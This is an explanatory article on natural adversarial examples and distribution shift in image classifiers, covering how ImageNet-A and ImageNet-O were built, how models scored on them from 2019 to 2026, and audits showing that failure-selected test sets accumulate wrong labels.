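# Natural adversarial examples, distribution shift and the failures that incomplete testing misses

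## Test scores, distribution shift and natural adversarial examples: the terms

A natural adversarial example is an ordinary, unmodified input that people handle easily but a machine-learning model gets wrong. In one case from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), an image classifier, a program that names what a picture shows, labeled a photograph of a swimming alligator "cliff". Models that make such errors can score very well on standard tests, so the errors cast doubt on the tests as well as the models. Much of the vocabulary comes from work on image classifiers, but it applies equally to models that process text or steer cars.

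### Training, testing and confidence

A classifier learns from a training set, a collection of inputs that each come with the correct answer, or label. A training algorithm adjusts numbers in the model, called parameters, until the model's answers match the labels as closely as possible. A close match is weak evidence that the model will work on new inputs, because it can memorise the labels. Developers therefore keep back a second collection, the held-out test set, and measure the fraction of its items that the finished model gets right. This fraction is the accuracy, and the rest is the error rate.

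The running example here is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and in particular the part used in an annual competition from 2010 onwards. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers searched Flickr and other sites for each class name, in several languages, and paid online workers to confirm that each picture showed the object. From 2012 the competition data had 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images.

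The organisers kept the labels of the 100,000 test images secret, so researchers who want a score without entering the competition use the 50,000 validation images as their test set, as *Ristretto* (2016), a paper on shrinking neural networks, describes. The name can be confusing, because elsewhere a validation set is the one that developers consult while tuning a model. The simplest measure is top-1 accuracy, the percentage of images for which the model's best guess matches the label. The competition accepted a correct label anywhere among five guesses.

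Besides an answer, a classifier gives a confidence. An ImageNet model computes a score z for each of the 1,000 classes, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_1000)]

The class with the largest number is the prediction, and that number is the prediction's confidence. In a well-calibrated model, confidence works as a probability of being right, so about 80% of the predictions made at 80% confidence are correct, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. The formula also has no option for "none of these", because the 1,000 numbers add up to 1 whatever the picture shows. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argues that a model given a request beyond its abilities should in effect answer "I don't know", and adds that most models in practical use cannot.

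### What a test score assumes

A developer wants to know a model's expected error, which is its average error over all the inputs that some population could supply. The test gives the empirical error, which is the average over the items in the test set. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list three conditions under which the empirical error is a sound estimate of the expected error. The test data must be independent of the model, the items must be independent draws from the same distribution (abbreviated "i.i.d."), and there must be enough items. A distribution is the rule, usually unknown, that determines how often each kind of input and label turns up.

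All this supports conclusions only about new inputs from that same distribution, so a test score predicts performance in use only if the future inputs come from it too. Recht and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, call the use of a test set from the same distribution "arguably the core assumption underlying machine learning", but note that researchers usually lack a precise definition of that distribution.

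ImageNet's validation and test sets match by construction, because the organisers collected the images together and split them at random. The training images came from the older ImageNet collection, which the organisers had gathered by the same procedure, so their match with the other two sets is close but depends on that procedure. Neither a random split nor a shared procedure links any of the three sets to the photographs that people will take with their phones next year. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that nobody can test the i.i.d. condition directly. They also note that the organisers dropped images on which the workers disagreed, which made the labels cleaner but may have made the sample less representative.

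The test set's independence from the model is also fragile. Hardt and Recht (2021) write in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* that a test set would ideally stay in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. In practice, researchers score many models on the same test set and keep the best. That model's score is partly luck, so it understates the true error. A change in the inputs is a separate problem, though either can make a model perform worse in use than it did on the test set.

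A held-out test set also shares any flaws in how the original data was collected. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Blood was harder to get from healthy older men than from sick patients, so the company asked university students to donate the healthy samples. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption, without detecting the disease. Testing it on held-out samples would not have exposed the problem, because the healthy ones would also have come from students.

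### Four kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or labels used to train and test a model and those it receives in use. Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and inputs from a different source are out-of-distribution. The kinds of shift can be separated using an input x and its correct label y. The term p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(y) is how often each label occurs. The term p(y given x) describes which label is correct for a particular input, and p(x given y) describes what the members of a class look like.

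The definitions of covariate and label shift below follow *Dive into Deep Learning*. The definition of subpopulation shift follows *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), and the definition of new classes follows *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which uses the term "semantic shift".

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
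| Covariate shift | p(x), the mix of inputs | p(y given x), the right label for each input | A classifier that learned cats and dogs from photographs gets cartoons |
| Label shift | p(y), how common each label is | p(x given y), the look of each class | A disease becomes more common, with the same symptoms as before |
| Subpopulation shift | The proportions of known subgroups | The inputs and labels within each subgroup | A doorbell camera that passed its test on a year of footage goes through a dark winter |
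| New classes | The set of possible labels | Nothing need change for the old classes | A plant-identification app gets a species that is not on its list |

The categories overlap. More dark footage is both a subpopulation shift and a covariate shift, since a person in the dark is still a person. The narrower term is useful because it allows a calculation, as the next example shows. Label shift is almost unavoidable for ImageNet models because the validation set has exactly 50 images of every class, while the world's photographs are spread far less evenly. Papers also use the terms differently. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines semantic shift as any change in p(y), which includes both a known disease becoming more common and a new disease appearing. The distinction matters because a model can still classify the known disease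 correctly but has no label for the new one.

The softmax is most harmful when an input belongs to a new class, because every available answer is wrong. Ideally the model would have low confidence in such cases, and it often does. But when Valdenegro-Toro tested a model trained on handwritten digits with small pictures of clothing, it made predictions with very little uncertainty for some of the clothes, and with a lot of uncertainty for some real digits.

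Sometimes the meaning of the labels changes while the inputs stay the same, which the textbook calls concept shift. Names for soft drinks, for instance, vary across the United States. In the extreme case, everyone starts calling cats dogs and dogs cats. The pictures would be the same as before, so inspecting them could not reveal that every answer was now wrong. There is therefore no general defence against distribution shift, and any method has to assume something about how the old and new distributions are related.

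### A worked example: from 95% to 77%

A slice is a subgroup of inputs that share a feature, such as photographs taken in the dark. Suppose that a classifier scores 95% on a test set in which 1% of the images are dark, and that it gets every dark image wrong. On a test of ImageNet's size the count goes like this:

- Of 50,000 images, 500 are dark and 49,500 are not.
- At 95% accuracy the model makes 2,500 errors. The dark images account for 500 of them, which leaves 2,000 for the rest.
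- Accuracy on the rest is 47,500 / 49,500, or about 95.96%.

Now let dark images make up 20% of the inputs in use, with the model and everything else as before:

accuracy in use = (0.20 × 0) + (0.80 × 0.9596) = 0.768, or about 77%

In the notation of subpopulation shift, the test distribution is a mixture of subgroups with weights α (here 0.01 and 0.99). In use, the weights become β (0.20 and 0.80). Accuracy within each subgroup stays the same, so overall accuracy changes only because the weights do. If dark images had risen to just 5% of inputs, accuracy would have been 91%; at half of all inputs, it would have been 48%. These figures assume that the model gets every dark image wrong, which is extreme. If it had got half of them right, with the same overall test score, accuracy at a 20% share would have been about 86%.

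Dark images accounted for one of the five percentage points of error on the test, so a developer reading the total would have no particular reason to worry about them. A second model that was 95% accurate on both dark and light images would have had the same score and would have stayed at 95% in use. This situation, in which many models fit the data and the test equally well but behave differently elsewhere, is called underspecification. A developer could tell the two models apart by scoring dark and light images separately, but only if the test contained dark images and somebody had thought to sort the images by lighting.

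A model that fails on a whole slice is often relying on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training and test data but is not what the task is about. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of green pasture, which can lead a model to answer "cow" because cows often stand on it.

### Perturbed inputs and natural ones

Most research on adversarial examples uses inputs that someone has altered. An adversarial perturbation is a small change computed to make a model err. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda picture that a network classifies correctly. After a carefully chosen change to the pixels, the network classifies the picture differently, although the two versions can look identical to a person.

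*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) sets out the usual formal version. Take a model f and an input x with correct label y. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change (for instance, the largest change to any one pixel value) and ε is the limit on it. An attacker who has the model's parameters can search for the δ that most increases the loss, the same measure of error that training tries to reduce.

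A natural adversarial example is an unaltered photograph, with no δ, and is adversarial because of how somebody chose it. Hendrycks and colleagues built a well-known test set called ImageNet-A by collecting real photographs and keeping clear ones that a particular classifier got wrong, and they count this kind of deliberate choice as adversarial. A proof that no change smaller than ε can alter a model's answer does not rule out mistakes on unaltered photographs. Unlike a perturbation, a natural adversarial example can also turn up in ordinary use, without an attacker.

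The phrase has had other meanings. In *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016) used "natural adversarial" for a misclassified image that an imperceptible change would correct. They trained 40 networks, each to recognise one attribute of a face, such as whether the person was young or wore earrings. For faces that the networks got wrong, they ran the standard attack in reverse, looking for a tiny perturbation that would produce the right answer. One such perturbation changed "female" to the correct "male". They reported that nearly 73% of the misclassified training images could be corrected this way.

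That definition covers images that fall just on the wrong side of a model's boundary between two answers. Unlike that definition, the one used here requires the image to be easy for people and sets no limit on how far wrong the model may be. The same photograph can meet both definitions, but the 73% is not an estimate of how common natural adversarial examples are as defined here.

### Two meanings of "unknown unknown"

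In its broad sense, an unknown unknown is a kind of failure that the developers did not foresee. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) uses the term for hazards that nobody has identified, unlike known unknowns, which people have identified but do not fully understand. Similarly, according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the driving-safety standard ISO 21448 aims to reduce the "unknown hazardous" scenarios until no unreasonable risk remains.

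Classifier research also uses "unknown unknown" in a narrower sense, to mean a wrong prediction made with high confidence. A known unknown is one made with low confidence. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost drew this contrast in *Beat the Machine* (2011), alluding to Donald Rumsfeld's remark about "things we don't know we don't know". Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016), illustrate unknown unknowns with a training set that contains black dogs, white cats and brown cats. Colour separates the two animals perfectly in that data, so a model may learn to rely on colour alone. Such a model would label a white dog "cat" with high confidence, and anyone who checked only the low-confidence predictions would miss the mistake.

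The two senses often coincide. If the developers never thought of white dogs, they probably did not collect any, so nothing in training lowered the model's confidence on them. Attenberg and colleagues, working on a filter for hate speech on web pages, looked for kinds of hate speech that its builders had not considered. The rare kinds they mention include hatred of dwarves and of data miners. If the filter passes such a page as harmless with full confidence, the page is an unknown unknown in both senses.

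But an error can fit one sense and not the other. Once the developers have found out about the white dogs, the error no longer surprises anyone, but the model keeps making it with the same confidence until someone retrains it. A failure that nobody foresaw may come with low confidence, and then a simple rule that sends doubtful cases to a person will catch it. An advantage of the narrow sense is that researchers can count such errors, given a confidence threshold and the correct labels. Whether a failure fits the broad sense depends on whose expectations are considered. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* gives the example of the 1987 stock market crash, which a few people saw as a known unknown and almost everybody else did not see coming.

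## ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O: test sets built from images that fool a classifier

Hendrycks and colleagues found the photograph of the swimming alligator while searching for natural adversarial examples, and they built two test sets from what they found. ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs of things that ImageNet models have labels for, and ImageNet-O has 2,000 pictures of things they have no labels for. The team released the work in 2019 and published a final version, with newer models added, in June 2021.

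Hendrycks and colleagues thought the standard ImageNet test was too easy. Its photographs tend to be simple, clear close-ups, and a model may get many of them right through shortcuts. Adversarial filtration keeps only the candidate images that one or more chosen models get wrong, which should remove most of the images that a simple shortcut solves. Researchers who work on text had already used a gentler version that deleted only the easiest items, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues kept only the hardest images.

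### Building ImageNet-A

The team started with 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen so that confusing any two would be an embarrassing mistake, like calling a Persian cat a candle, rather than a forgivable one, like calling a Norwich terrier a Norfolk terrier. They avoided rare classes such as "snow leopard", products that had changed a lot since 2012 such as "iPod", broad classes such as "spiral", and classes such as "valley" that often appear in the background of pictures. They also tried to avoid classes that overlap, such as "honeycomb" and "bee house".

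"Natural Adversarial Examples" took its candidate images from iNaturalist (a site where people post and identify sightings of plants and animals), Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo, and provisionally treated users' labels and tags as correct. ImageNet's own test images would not have been enough, because the filter would have left some classes with no images.

For the filter they used ResNet-50, a popular convolutional network. Networks of this design scan the whole picture for small patterns with the same set of detectors. The team ran two versions. One had learned all 1,000 classes and then had further training on the 200. The other had only the original training, but could answer only with one of the 200. Each image then had to get through four stages:

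1. Both versions classified ten crops of the image, which are overlapping cut-outs. If either version got any crop right, the team deleted the image.
2. They also deleted it if either version gave the correct class a confidence above 15%. This removes near misses, where the right answer came a close second.
3. Some mistakes, such as confusing Persian cats with lynxes, turned up far more often than others. The team kept at most 15 images of each confusion.
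4. People went through the resulting shortlist and kept images that were clear, had the right label and showed only one of the classes.

Graduate students did the last stage of work on the two test sets, which took them several months. They memorised the class list because a large share of photographs contain objects from more than one class, and the usual annotation methods handle such photographs poorly.

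The selected photographs are quite unlike ImageNet's own. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares two image collections using the statistics of the features that a neural network extracts from each. This distance is about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test sets, and about 50 between ImageNet-A and either of them. People can still name what the photographs show. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students get about 90% right, though someone who had not studied the class list would probably do worse.

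### What the dragonfly counts mean

For one class, the team gave the number of images left at each stage.

| Stage | Dragonfly images left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded from iNaturalist | 81,413 | |
| After the two classifiers | 8,925 | 11.0% |
| After the cap on repeated confusions | 1,452 | 16.3% |
| After selection by hand | 80 | 5.5% |

None of these percentages is an error rate. An ordinary test gives a model one view of each picture and 1,000 possible answers. A dragonfly photograph passed this filter only if two classifiers failed on all ten views of it, with only 200 answers to choose from. A ResNet-50's error rate on the same photographs in an ordinary test was therefore probably well above 11%.

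*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) shows how much the rule matters. It ran a close copy of the filter on ImageNet's own validation images, with one ResNet-50 instead of two. With a single central crop and all 1,000 answers available, a ResNet-50 gets about a quarter of the 50,000 images wrong. On the 10,000 images from ImageNet-A's classes, the ten-crop rule let through 6.9% with all 1,000 answers available and 2.3% with only the 200. Some of the difference between a quarter and 6.9% comes from the choice of classes, since the full set includes the lookalike terriers. The drop from 6.9% to 2.3% comes only from shortening the list of answers.

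Some iNaturalist users will have mislabelled their photographs, and in some photographs the dragonfly may be too small or blurred for anyone to recognise. These images survive the filter and push the 11% in the opposite direction, but we learn nothing about the model from them. Guo's experiment had this problem too, with a wrong label on about a quarter of the few surviving images.

The later ratios depend even more on the team's choices. The fall from 8,925 to 1,452 follows from the cap of 15, so it reflects how repetitive the mistakes were, not how common they were. It also gives a rough idea of their variety. If the cap applies to each pair of true and predicted classes, 1,452 images require at least 97 different wrong answers for dragonflies alone. The fall to 80 mostly reflects how much time the students had, because hundreds more images on the shortlist would have been good enough.

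So 80 in 81,413, or about one in a thousand, is not necessarily the rate at which dragonfly photographs fool a classifier. The counts do show that many natural adversarial examples were easy to find, at least with a large pool of photographs and a fixed model to test them on. They may also reflect a distribution shift. The iNaturalist dragonflies passed selection nearly five times as often as ImageNet's own photographs did in Guo's replay, even though they had to fool two classifiers instead of one. But this compares one class with 200, and dragonflies may be harder to classify than most.

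### ImageNet-O and the precision-recall measure

ImageNet-O tests whether a model has low confidence when none of its labels fits. The candidate images came from ImageNet-22K, a much larger collection that includes the 1,000 competition classes. Hendrycks and colleagues removed those classes, ran a ResNet-50 on the remaining images, and kept the ones it assigned to a competition class with high confidence. They then picked 2,000 clear images from these by hand.

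Earlier tests of this kind used textures, photographs of scenes or synthetic blobs as the unfamiliar inputs. A detector can often recognise such pictures from simple image statistics, without identifying what they show. ImageNet-O takes its pictures from ImageNet-22K, whose images were collected in the same way as the competition's, so they are unfamiliar in subject but not in style. For example, ImageNet has a class for triceratops but not for *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which appears in ImageNet-O. Other pictures show verdigris, the green coating that forms on copper.

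Accuracy makes no sense here, because no answer is correct. Instead the team asked how well a model's confidence separates these anomalies from ordinary images. They again chose 200 classes (a different list from ImageNet-A's), and mixed the 10,000 ordinary validation images of those classes with the 2,000 anomalies. Each image gets an anomaly score, which is higher when the model's confidence in its best answer is lower. A user of the detector would pick a threshold and flag every image above it. Two quantities then describe the result:

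precision = anomalies flagged / all images flagged

recall = anomalies flagged / all anomalies

A strict threshold flags few images, so it may have high precision but low recall, while a loose one catches most anomalies along with many ordinary images. Plotting precision against recall for every possible threshold gives a curve. The area under this curve, known as AUPR, is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, and it is 100% for a perfect detector.

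The chance level is 16.67%, the anomalies' share of the mixture (2,000 of 12,000 images). If a detector assigns scores at random and flags 1,200 images, it will catch on average 200 anomalies and 1,000 ordinary images, so precision is 200 / 1,200, or 16.67%, and recall is 10%. If it flags 6,000 images, recall rises to 50% but precision is still 1,000 / 6,000, or 16.67%. The precision-recall curve is therefore a flat line at 16.67%, and the area under it is also 16.67%. A detector that ranked every anomaly below every ordinary image would do worse than chance, with an area of about 1 − 5 ln(1.2), or 9%.

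A ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, slightly below chance. A poor result was expected because its confidence scores had determined which images went into the set. But DenseNet-121, a convolutional network that wasn't used to select the images, scored 16.1%, and the best model tested reached only 24.8%. Other ways of computing an anomaly score barely helped. Training an extra part of the network to estimate the network's confidence lowered the result to 14.3%, and using the model's top score before the softmax changed it by a few tenths of a point at most.

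Some of the models' confidence was justified, because a later inspection cited by Guo found that 20% of the pictures contained an object from ImageNet's own classes. The test also works only for models that have not trained on the missing classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it becomes trivial for a model trained on ImageNet-22K. It is probably also a poor test of models trained on billions of pictures from the web, since those pictures are likely to include missing classes such as *Tyrannosaurus*.

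### First results

ImageNet-A covers 200 ImageNet classes. Ordinary classifiers usually label at least 90% of the normal ImageNet photographs in those classes correctly. DenseNet-121 labeled about 2% of ImageNet-A correctly, a drop that Hendrycks and colleagues put at approximately 90%. Random guessing would get 0.5% right.

The two classifiers used in the filter should score about zero, because the team deleted every image that either one classified correctly. For a fair baseline, the team trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch. They then tried several ways of improving it and also tested other designs.

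| Model or change | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-O AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| New ResNet-50 (baseline) | 2.17% | 16.2% |
| Adversarial training | 1.68% | |
| AugMix | 3.8% | |
| Mixup | 6.6% | |
| CutMix | 7.3% | |
| Extra training on photographs of places | 1.56% | 14.9% |
| Extra training on ImageNet-21K | 11.41% | 21.9% |
| ResNet-152 (a deeper ResNet) | 6.05% | 18.0% |
| Res2Net-152 (best convolutional network) | 22.4% | 23.9% |
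| DeiT-base (vision transformer) | 28.2% | 24.8% |

Adversarial training, the standard defence against computed attacks, trains a model on perturbed images so that small perturbations affect it less. On ImageNet-A it did slightly worse than no defence, with about 126 photographs classified correctly instead of 163. AugMix, Mixup and CutMix are data augmentation methods, which alter the training images to make them more varied. CutMix, for example, pastes part of one picture over another. The best of these methods raised accuracy by about five percentage points. Training on images with the textures of paintings, which had greatly improved results on artificially corrupted photographs, raised it by 0.13 points.

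Additional labelled data helped somewhat more. ImageNet-21K has about 14 million images in roughly 21,000 classes, more than ten times as many images as the competition's training set. A ResNet-50 trained first on ImageNet-21K and then on the usual 1,000 classes reached 11.41% accuracy. Training first on a large collection of photographs of places gave no improvement, although other researchers had found that it produced different internal features.

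The team then trained the baseline ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, about 6,000 labeled photographs, and tested it on the remaining 20%. Accuracy stayed below 2%, and below 5% with five guesses per image. If a few simple quirks had caused most of the failures, this training should have corrected some of them. But the result is weaker evidence than it seems, because 6,000 photographs is only about 30 per class, and the team had capped each confusion at 15 images, which limited how often the same mistake could appear in both parts.

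The biggest gains came from changing the network's architecture. Res2Net, a modified ResNet that handles details at several scales within each block, reached 22.4% in its largest version. DeiT, a vision transformer, uses no convolutions. It cuts the picture into patches and learns which ones to relate to one another. The largest DeiT tested reached 28.2%, but it is unclear how much of its gain came from the design. The small DeiT beat a Res2Net of similar size by about 4.5 points, but DeiT's training included Mixup, which had added about 4 points to a ResNet.

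Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better architectures were a promising route to robustness. Their comparison supports this only for the amounts of training data they tried.

### What the failures look like

The team looked through tens of thousands of candidate images and described several kinds of mistake. They also used heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction.

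Some mistakes suggest that a model has learned some concepts too broadly. The model classified thin lines radiating from a point as a harvestman, a spider-like animal with very long legs. It also applied the label "tricycle" to bicycles and even circles, and "digital clock" to keyboards and calculators.

In other cases the model seemed to rely on colour and texture, as the team thought it did with several of the dragonfly photographs. In a small demonstration, they changed only the colours of an image that a classifier had confidently called a banana, and the classifier then named the object correctly.

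Models also often misclassified images because of the background. ImageNet training attaches one label to the whole picture, so anything that often appears near an object can become evidence for it. Models predicted "nail" from wood, "shovel" from snow, and "hummingbird" from a hummingbird feeder with no bird there. They predicted "white-headed capuchin", a monkey often photographed in trees, from leafy branches.

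The alligator illustrates a different problem. Several frames of the animal swimming look much alike to a person, but the classifier's answers jumped between unrelated classes, including "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". No single misleading cue explains these jumps very well. They are a practical concern for anyone using a classifier on video, but they are also a clue that something is wrong, since the animal stays the same between frames.

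These explanations are interpretations of pictures that the filter had already selected for failure. Nobody counted how often each kind of mistake occurred, or how often a model was shown wood and did not predict "nail". The team tested only the banana explanation, by changing one property of the picture and keeping the rest the same. Testing the others would take similar experiments.

### Why transfer was a surprise

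Transfer occurs when images selected because one model fails on them also fool other models. DenseNet-121 classified only 2% of ImageNet-A correctly, although the images were selected using a different model's mistakes. That is much more transfer than one might reasonably have expected. If two models each get 90% of ordinary photographs right and their mistakes are unrelated, the second should get about 90% of the first one's failures right. The true figure should be lower than that, because some photographs are harder than others for every model.

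Earlier research had also given reasons to doubt that examples that fool one model would fool others. Hendrycks and colleagues point to a 2018 comparison of 18 image classifiers by Su and colleagues, which found that most computed perturbations transfer only within the same family of models. When Bisk and colleagues filtered text in a 2019 study, items that fooled the language model BERT did not reliably fool GPT-1, even though GPT-1 was the weaker model.

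The ImageNet-A photographs were selected because they fooled ResNet-50, but they also fool weaker and stronger models. AlexNet, the much older and weaker network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, classified only 1.77% of them correctly. A large ResNeXt, which is more accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary images, classified 10.2% correctly. DeiT, which has a fundamentally different design, still misclassified more than 70%. The photographs therefore expose weaknesses that these models share, not just peculiarities of ResNet-50.

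The models all learned from the same 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, with whatever shortcuts those contain. This would explain why the places data did not help, since that model also had its final training on ImageNet. But the shared data cannot be the whole explanation, because DeiT-base learned from the same photographs and got 13 times as many right as the baseline ResNet-50. Wrong labels also account for some of the agreement, because a mislabelled photograph counts as a failure for every model that recognises the object.

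For a developer, a second model may be a poor safeguard. Averaging the answers of several ImageNet classifiers would probably still give the wrong answer for most of ImageNet-A. Comparing their answers might work better, because two models that are both wrong may still disagree. The published accuracies count only right answers, so they do not show how often two models made the same mistake.

The results also did not show how far transfer would extend. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that computer vision models in general share weaknesses, but nearly every model they tested was trained on ImageNet alone, and the rest were trained on at most about 14 million images. Other groups were already training on hundreds of times as many.

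### ImageNet-A scores from 2019 to 2026

The 22.4% was only the best result among the convolutional networks that the team tested. Before the paper's final version came out, *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) had reported 49.6% for EfficientNet-L2, a very large convolutional network trained without extra data, and 61.0% for a ResNeXt trained on 3.5 billion images with user-supplied tags.

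Noisy Student, the method in that paper's title, did better still. A trained "teacher" model labels 300 million unlabelled images. A "student" model then trains on these images and ImageNet, while the training procedure distorts the images and randomly switches off parts of the student's network. The student becomes the next teacher, and the process repeats. After three rounds, EfficientNet-L2 scored 83.7% on ImageNet-A. It correctly classified one photograph of a dragonfly by a lotus leaf, which the ordinary version had labelled a bullfrog.

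With the architecture held fixed, the extra images and the new training method together added 34 points, more than the 20 points by which the best convolutional network beat the baseline in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests. Training on web-scale collections also raised scores on many other shifted test sets.

Scores on ImageNet-A had passed 90% by 2022. *Model soups* (2022) started from a large vision transformer trained on JFT-3B, Google's internal collection of about three billion images. The method trains many copies of a model further with different settings, then averages their parameters into a single model. A model made by averaging 14 copies scored 92.67% on ImageNet-A.

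Recent papers test their models in other ways, so their scores are not always directly comparable. In a zero-shot test, a model that has learned from pictures and their captions picks the class name that best matches the photograph, without further training on ImageNet. Meta's *Perception Encoder* (2025) scored 92.6% this way, against 90.5% for Google's SigLIP 2. In a linear probe, researchers freeze the model and train only a simple final layer on ImageNet. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, report a linear-probe score of 86.9% for DINOv3, another Meta model, which learned from images without captions. They also ran the linear probe on Perception Encoder and got 89.0%, so the change of test lowered that model's score by 3.6 points.

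The newest result is 93.2%, from the largest model in *MoE-ViE* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026). The model is a mixture of experts, a network of many sub-networks, only a few of which are active for any part of an image.

| Year | Model | Type of test | ImageNet-A accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | EfficientNet-L2 | Trained on ImageNet only | 49.6% | *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* |
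| 2019 | EfficientNet-L2 with Noisy Student | ImageNet and 300 million unlabelled images | 83.7% | *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* |
| 2022 | Average of 14 vision transformers | Further training on ImageNet | 92.67% | *Model soups* |
| 2025 | Perception Encoder | Zero-shot | 92.6% | *Perception Encoder* |
| 2025 | DINOv3 | Linear probe | 86.9% | Siméoni and colleagues |
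| 2026 | MoE-ViE | Zero-shot | 93.2% | Zhang and colleagues |

The best models now score above the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for people. Most of these photographs are therefore no longer natural adversarial examples for those models, though they still are for a ResNet-50. The top score has risen only about half a point since 2022. Some of the remaining errors may be due to wrong labels, since an audit by Guo suggests that roughly 10% of the labels are wrong, though that estimate is very uncertain.

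High scores on these 7,500 photographs are also weaker evidence than high scores on a random sample would be. The photographs were selected because ResNet-50 misclassified them, and a newer model may fail worst on other images. Repeating the procedure with a 2026 model as the filter would produce a different set, on which that model would score close to zero, as ResNet-50 does on this one.

Even among recent models, standard accuracy doesn't reliably predict ImageNet-A accuracy. *Perception Encoder* reports that DFN-H+ gets 84.3% on ImageNet and 79.6% on ImageNet-A, while the mid-sized Perception Encoder gets 83.5% and 89.0%. Small models still score much lower on ImageNet-A. The smallest Perception Encoder gets 62.4%, and SigLIP-B, an older model of about the same size, gets 45.1%. As a baseline for their own design, Zhang and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on 12.8 billion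 image-text samples. It scored 27.8% on ImageNet-A, slightly less than DeiT-base, which was trained only on ImageNet.

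## Audits of failure-selected test sets: hard images, wrong labels and selection effects

A test marks an answer wrong whenever it differs from the label, even if the label is wrong. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) shows an ImageNet photograph of a suspension bridge labelled "pier". A classifier that recognises the bridge gets no credit, however good it is, so the photograph would probably survive adversarial filtration with almost any model. A filter that keeps the images a model gets wrong may therefore collect wrong labels along with hard images.

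### Two relabellings of ImageNet

Guo measured this effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which two teams have relabelled. Volkov and colleagues produced the newer labels, ReImageNet. They trained seven annotators and gave each one groups of related classes, so that the same person studied similar-looking classes together. The annotators wrote working definitions for the classes, then drew a box around each object that a viewer would notice at once. They had first tried to label every visible object, but the result depended too much on how hard each person looked.

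Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Their own labels aren't perfect either, as the annotators were not wildlife experts and could see suggestions from models, which may have influenced them. In an earlier check of difficult images on which GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators, they adopted or added the model's answer about half the time.

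In the older relabelling, ReaL, from 2020, raters accepted or rejected classes that a set of models had proposed. Guo used ReImageNet as the main standard, under which 11.1% of the labels are wrong, and ReaL as a check, under which 15.7% are. The two agree on whether a label is right for 86% of images, while two unrelated lists with these error rates would agree on about 77%. Of the 5,410 labels that are wrong under ReImageNet, only 3,008 are also wrong under ReaL. The exact percentages below therefore depend on which relabelling is used, but the overall pattern holds under both.

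### What survives when every model fails

Guo ran 103 public classifiers on these images, including 66 that were trained on ImageNet labels and served as the main filters. When more classifiers had to misclassify an image for it to be selected, a larger share of the selected images had wrong labels.

| Images kept | Share of all images | Survivors with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% |
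| Those that one ResNet-50 gets wrong | 23.5% | 28% |
| Those that at least 50 of 66 classifiers get wrong | 11.5% | 42% |
| Those that all 66 classifiers get wrong | 3.8% | 61% |

The strictest filter left 1,892 images, and ReImageNet gives a clear result for 1,833 of them. Wrong labels account for 61%, and another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a model may have named one of the others. Only 204 images, or 11%, are correctly labelled pictures of a single object for which no model names anything that is there, which is what the builder of a hard test set would want. Under ReaL, the share of wrong labels is higher, at 69%.

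A simple relation connects these numbers:

share of survivors with a wrong label = π × c / f

Here π is the share of wrong labels in the whole collection, c is the share of all wrongly labelled images that survive, and f is the share of all images that survive. For the strictest filter:

- π = 5,410 / 48,912 = 11.1%, counting only images with a definite verdict.
- f = 1,833 / 48,912 = 3.75%.
- c = about 1,118 / 5,410 = 20.7%.
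- π × c / f = 0.111 × 0.207 / 0.0375 = 0.61.

The relation holds for any filter, because it only counts the same images in two ways, but Guo had to measure c. If filtration removed wrongly and correctly labelled images at the same rate, c would equal f and the error rate would stay at 11.1%. Only about 715 of the 43,502 correctly labelled images (1.6%) survived, so a wrongly labelled image was about 13 times as likely to survive.

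Guo also found that each time the number of surviving images halves, the share of wrong labels among them rises by a factor of about 1.4. Each halving therefore removes about 30% of the wrongly labelled images and more than half of the correctly labelled ones. This pattern, fitted on the 66 classifiers, predicted the results for two other families of models to within 2.4 percentage points on average. On a new collection of ImageNet-style photographs, it underestimated the share of wrong labels left by strict filters. It predicted 46% wrong labels among the images that all 66 classifiers missed, but human relabelling found 67%.

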